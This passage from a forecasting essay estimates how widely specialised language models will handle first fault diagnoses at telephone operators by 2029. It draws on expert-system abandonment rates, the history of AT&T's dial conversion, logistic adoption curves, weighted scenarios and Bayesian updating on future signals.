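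XCON was also hard to keep up to date. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 and Beyond* that Carnegie Mellon University delivered it to DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules, and that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day.

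Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a 1987 catalogue to trace a group of commercial expert systems by telephone. Over the following five years, companies had abandoned or stopped using most of them, while about a third continued to thrive. Companies usually dropped a system because users hadn't accepted it, its developers had left, the handover to maintenance had gone badly, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because it had failed technically or financially. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that.

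Counting published expert systems would have suggested much wider use than surveying organisations did. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but a count based on publications doesn't fall when a company stops using a system without announcing it. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, which surveyed British organisations directly, reports very little use.

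If a third of systems survive five years, about 20% disappear each year. At that rate, 20 new specialised models a year for five years would leave about 67 working instead of 100. A forecast of M based on announcements should therefore subtract the models that companies have dropped.

Specialised language models avoid the work of maintaining hand-written rules, which burdened XCON, but retraining replaces some of that work. Most of the causes of abandonment that Gill found were not technical. A telephone company with only one specialist who understands its fault model is in the same position as the owner of an expert system whose developer was about to leave. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) also found that long-term use was related to how a system had changed its users' jobs, so technicians who feel reduced to approving a model's diagnoses may go back to making their own.

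Some expert systems did last. Westinghouse put one into service in 1985 to monitor power-station generators. Thirty years later, after at least five rewrites, it covered more than 1,200 turbines and generators for Siemens, which had bought the business. The manufacturer ran the system for its customers and kept engineers working on the rules. If specialised fault models follow the same pattern, the ones equipment suppliers maintain should outlast the ones individual operators build.

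### Check how long other technologies took

AT&T's replacement of human operators with automatic exchanges also involved one narrow task and took almost 60 years from the first installation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of the automatic exchange to 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had 32% of its system on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and replaced the last local operators in 1978.

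Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost, so AT&T had to redesign all of that work as well. Callers also asked for an exchange by name, but a dial could only send digits, so AT&T put letters on the dial. At first, automatic exchanges were profitable only in large markets, and many customers lived in small ones.

A fault diagnosis also determines which technician goes out and what parts to take. A model fits into the existing routine if it only writes a probable cause on the ticket, but not if it dispatches the technician. Models could therefore spread to first diagnoses much faster than to repairs, so it makes sense to forecast them separately.

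*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) used twelve innovations in four industries to test a model of how new techniques spread from firm to firm. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American coal, steel, railway and brewing firms to begin using an important new technique. Techniques spread faster when they were more profitable, and large firms tended to start sooner. These studies cover only techniques that succeeded. *Time for a Change* points out that most inventions go nowhere, and a list of diffusion times leaves those out.

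Electronic health records spread quickly through American hospitals after Congress passed a law in 2009 to promote them, which included payments for hospitals that used them. MeriTalk's *Nearly All Hospitals Have Electronic Health Records, Study Finds* gives the share of hospitals with at least a basic system as 9.4% in 2008, 12.2% in 2009 and 83.8% in 2015. Nothing comparable is pushing telephone operators towards specialised models.

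### Fit a curve, but don't trust its ceiling

Technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few new users remain. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here f(t) is the share of users in year t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, r sets the speed of the spread, and m is the year the share reaches half the ceiling. Under this formula, the ratio of users to remaining potential users, f/(K − f), grows by the same factor every year, so it is easy to work out by hand.

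Suppose 10% of operators use a technology in one year and 20% in the next. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of current users to operators who have yet to adopt rises from 10/90 to 20/80, so it multiplies by 2.25 a year. If the ceiling is 30%, the ratio rises from 10/20 to 20/10, so it multiplies by 4 a year. Both logistic curves pass exactly through the two known points.

| Years after the 20% figure | Ceiling 30% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
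|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 33% | 36% |
| 2 | 29% | 45% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| 5 | 30% | 59% | 94% |

The formula has three unknowns, so it takes at least three data points to determine it, and real figures are too rough for three to be enough. *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (data.europa.eu) puts the share of EU firms using AI at 7.7% in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives Eurostat's EU figures as 8.06% in 2023 and 13.48% in 2024.

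The curve that passes through the last three figures has a ceiling of about 37%. If the 2025 figure had been 19%, the ceiling would have been 28%, and with 21% it would have been 58%. A one-point change in a survey result, which a new question or a different sample could easily cause, would therefore move the long-run forecast by 9 to 21 points. *Information and Communication Technologies in Businesses in 2025* (Lefebvre, 2026) reports that the share in France was 18% in 2025, eight points more than in 2024 and three times the 2023 figure. That growth is slightly faster than a curve with a ceiling of 100% allows, so the French figures are not evidence of a lower ceiling.

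Comparing the curve's predictions with old data shows when the curve is reliable. Each prediction in the table uses only the two earlier figures and assumes a ceiling of 100%. The hospital figure for 2013 comes from ONC's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2014).

| Technology | Figures used | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 9.4% in 2008, 12.2% in 2009 | 31% in 2013, 45% in 2015 | 59%, 84% |
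| AI in EU firms | 7.65% in 2021, 8.06% in 2023 | 8.5% in 2025 | 20% |
| AI in EU firms | 8.06% in 2023, 13.48% in 2024 | 22% in 2025 | 20% |
| Dial telephones | 32% in 1930, 60% in 1940 | 99% in 1976 | Complete in 1978 |

The curve missed badly when the early figures came before a sudden change, such as the hospital law or the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. It did very well for telephones, where the figures came from the middle of the change and AT&T meant to convert every exchange. The near-perfect date is partly luck, since the curve reaches 98% in 1970.

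Specialised models are still at an early stage of adoption, where a logistic curve is least reliable. Gartner estimates their share of spending at 12% in 2025 and 17% in 2026. A logistic curve through those two estimates reaches 24% in 2029 if the share eventually levels off at 25%, and 41% if it levels off at 100%.

A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling on adoption from the work itself. Suppose specialised models are worth training only for common faults, which make up 70% of tickets, and only for operators or suppliers with enough cases, who handle half of those tickets. Adoption could then reach at most 35% of tickets, however fast it grows at first.

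### Work out three scenarios

The range of 0.7% to 11% depends on the assumption that errors in the three shares are independent, which is doubtful. A supplier that builds a specialised model into its network software raises both A and M, and a general-purpose model that becomes very good at diagnosis raises A and C while lowering M. Separate scenarios can account for shares that change together. The results below combine the ranges within each scenario as before.

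| | Operators move slowly | General-purpose models do the work | Suppliers build in specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operators using a model | 25–40% | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| C: faults the model diagnoses | 10–25% | 40–60% | 35–55% |
| M: diagnoses from a specialised model | 10–30% | 3–10% | 25–50% |
| Share of first diagnoses in 2029 | 0.4–2% | 0.8–3% | 6–14% |
| Middle of the range | 0.9% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
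| Chance of the scenario | 30% | 45% | 25% |

These chances are judgements. General-purpose models get the highest chance because their scores on fault-finding tests have risen fast, and because an operator can start using one without a training project. The slow scenario gets 30% because AI use in networking has barely grown by IDC's measure, and 2029 is only three years away. Suppliers have the cases and the staff to build specialised models, but the clearest example, Calix, has published no figures.

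The average of the middle values, weighted by these chances, is 3.3%. About 70% of that average comes from the supplier scenario, which has only a one-in-four chance, so the most likely outcome is lower, at 1–2%.

### Decide what would change the estimate

A forecaster should write down now which events would change the scenarios' chances, because it is easy to explain away a surprise afterwards.

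| Signal to watch for | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A network supplier reports how many of its customers' tickets its specialised model diagnoses first | Raises M if the number is large |
| A frontier model, given the cut-offs in writing, matches tuned models on faults from a real operator | Lowers M |
| Operators let a model enter a cause before an engineer sees the ticket | Raises C |
| IDC's figure for substantial use of AI in networking stays near 32% through 2027 | Lowers A |
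| Companies that launched specialised models in 2025 and 2026 have dropped them by 2028 | Lowers M, as with the expert systems |

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move the estimate. Each scenario's new chance is its old chance multiplied by the probability of seeing the signal in that scenario, divided by the total for all three. Suppose a large supplier reports by the end of 2027 that its specialised model makes the first diagnosis on at least a tenth of its customers' tickets. A forecaster might expect that with a probability of 60% in the supplier scenario, 10% if general-purpose models do the work and 5% if operators move slowly. The supplier scenario's chance would then rise from 25% to

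(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

and the average forecast from 3.3% to 7%. If no supplier reported anything of the kind by then, the supplier scenario's chance would fall to 13% and the average to 2.3%. Silence is the weaker signal because a supplier might have such a model and not publish the figure.
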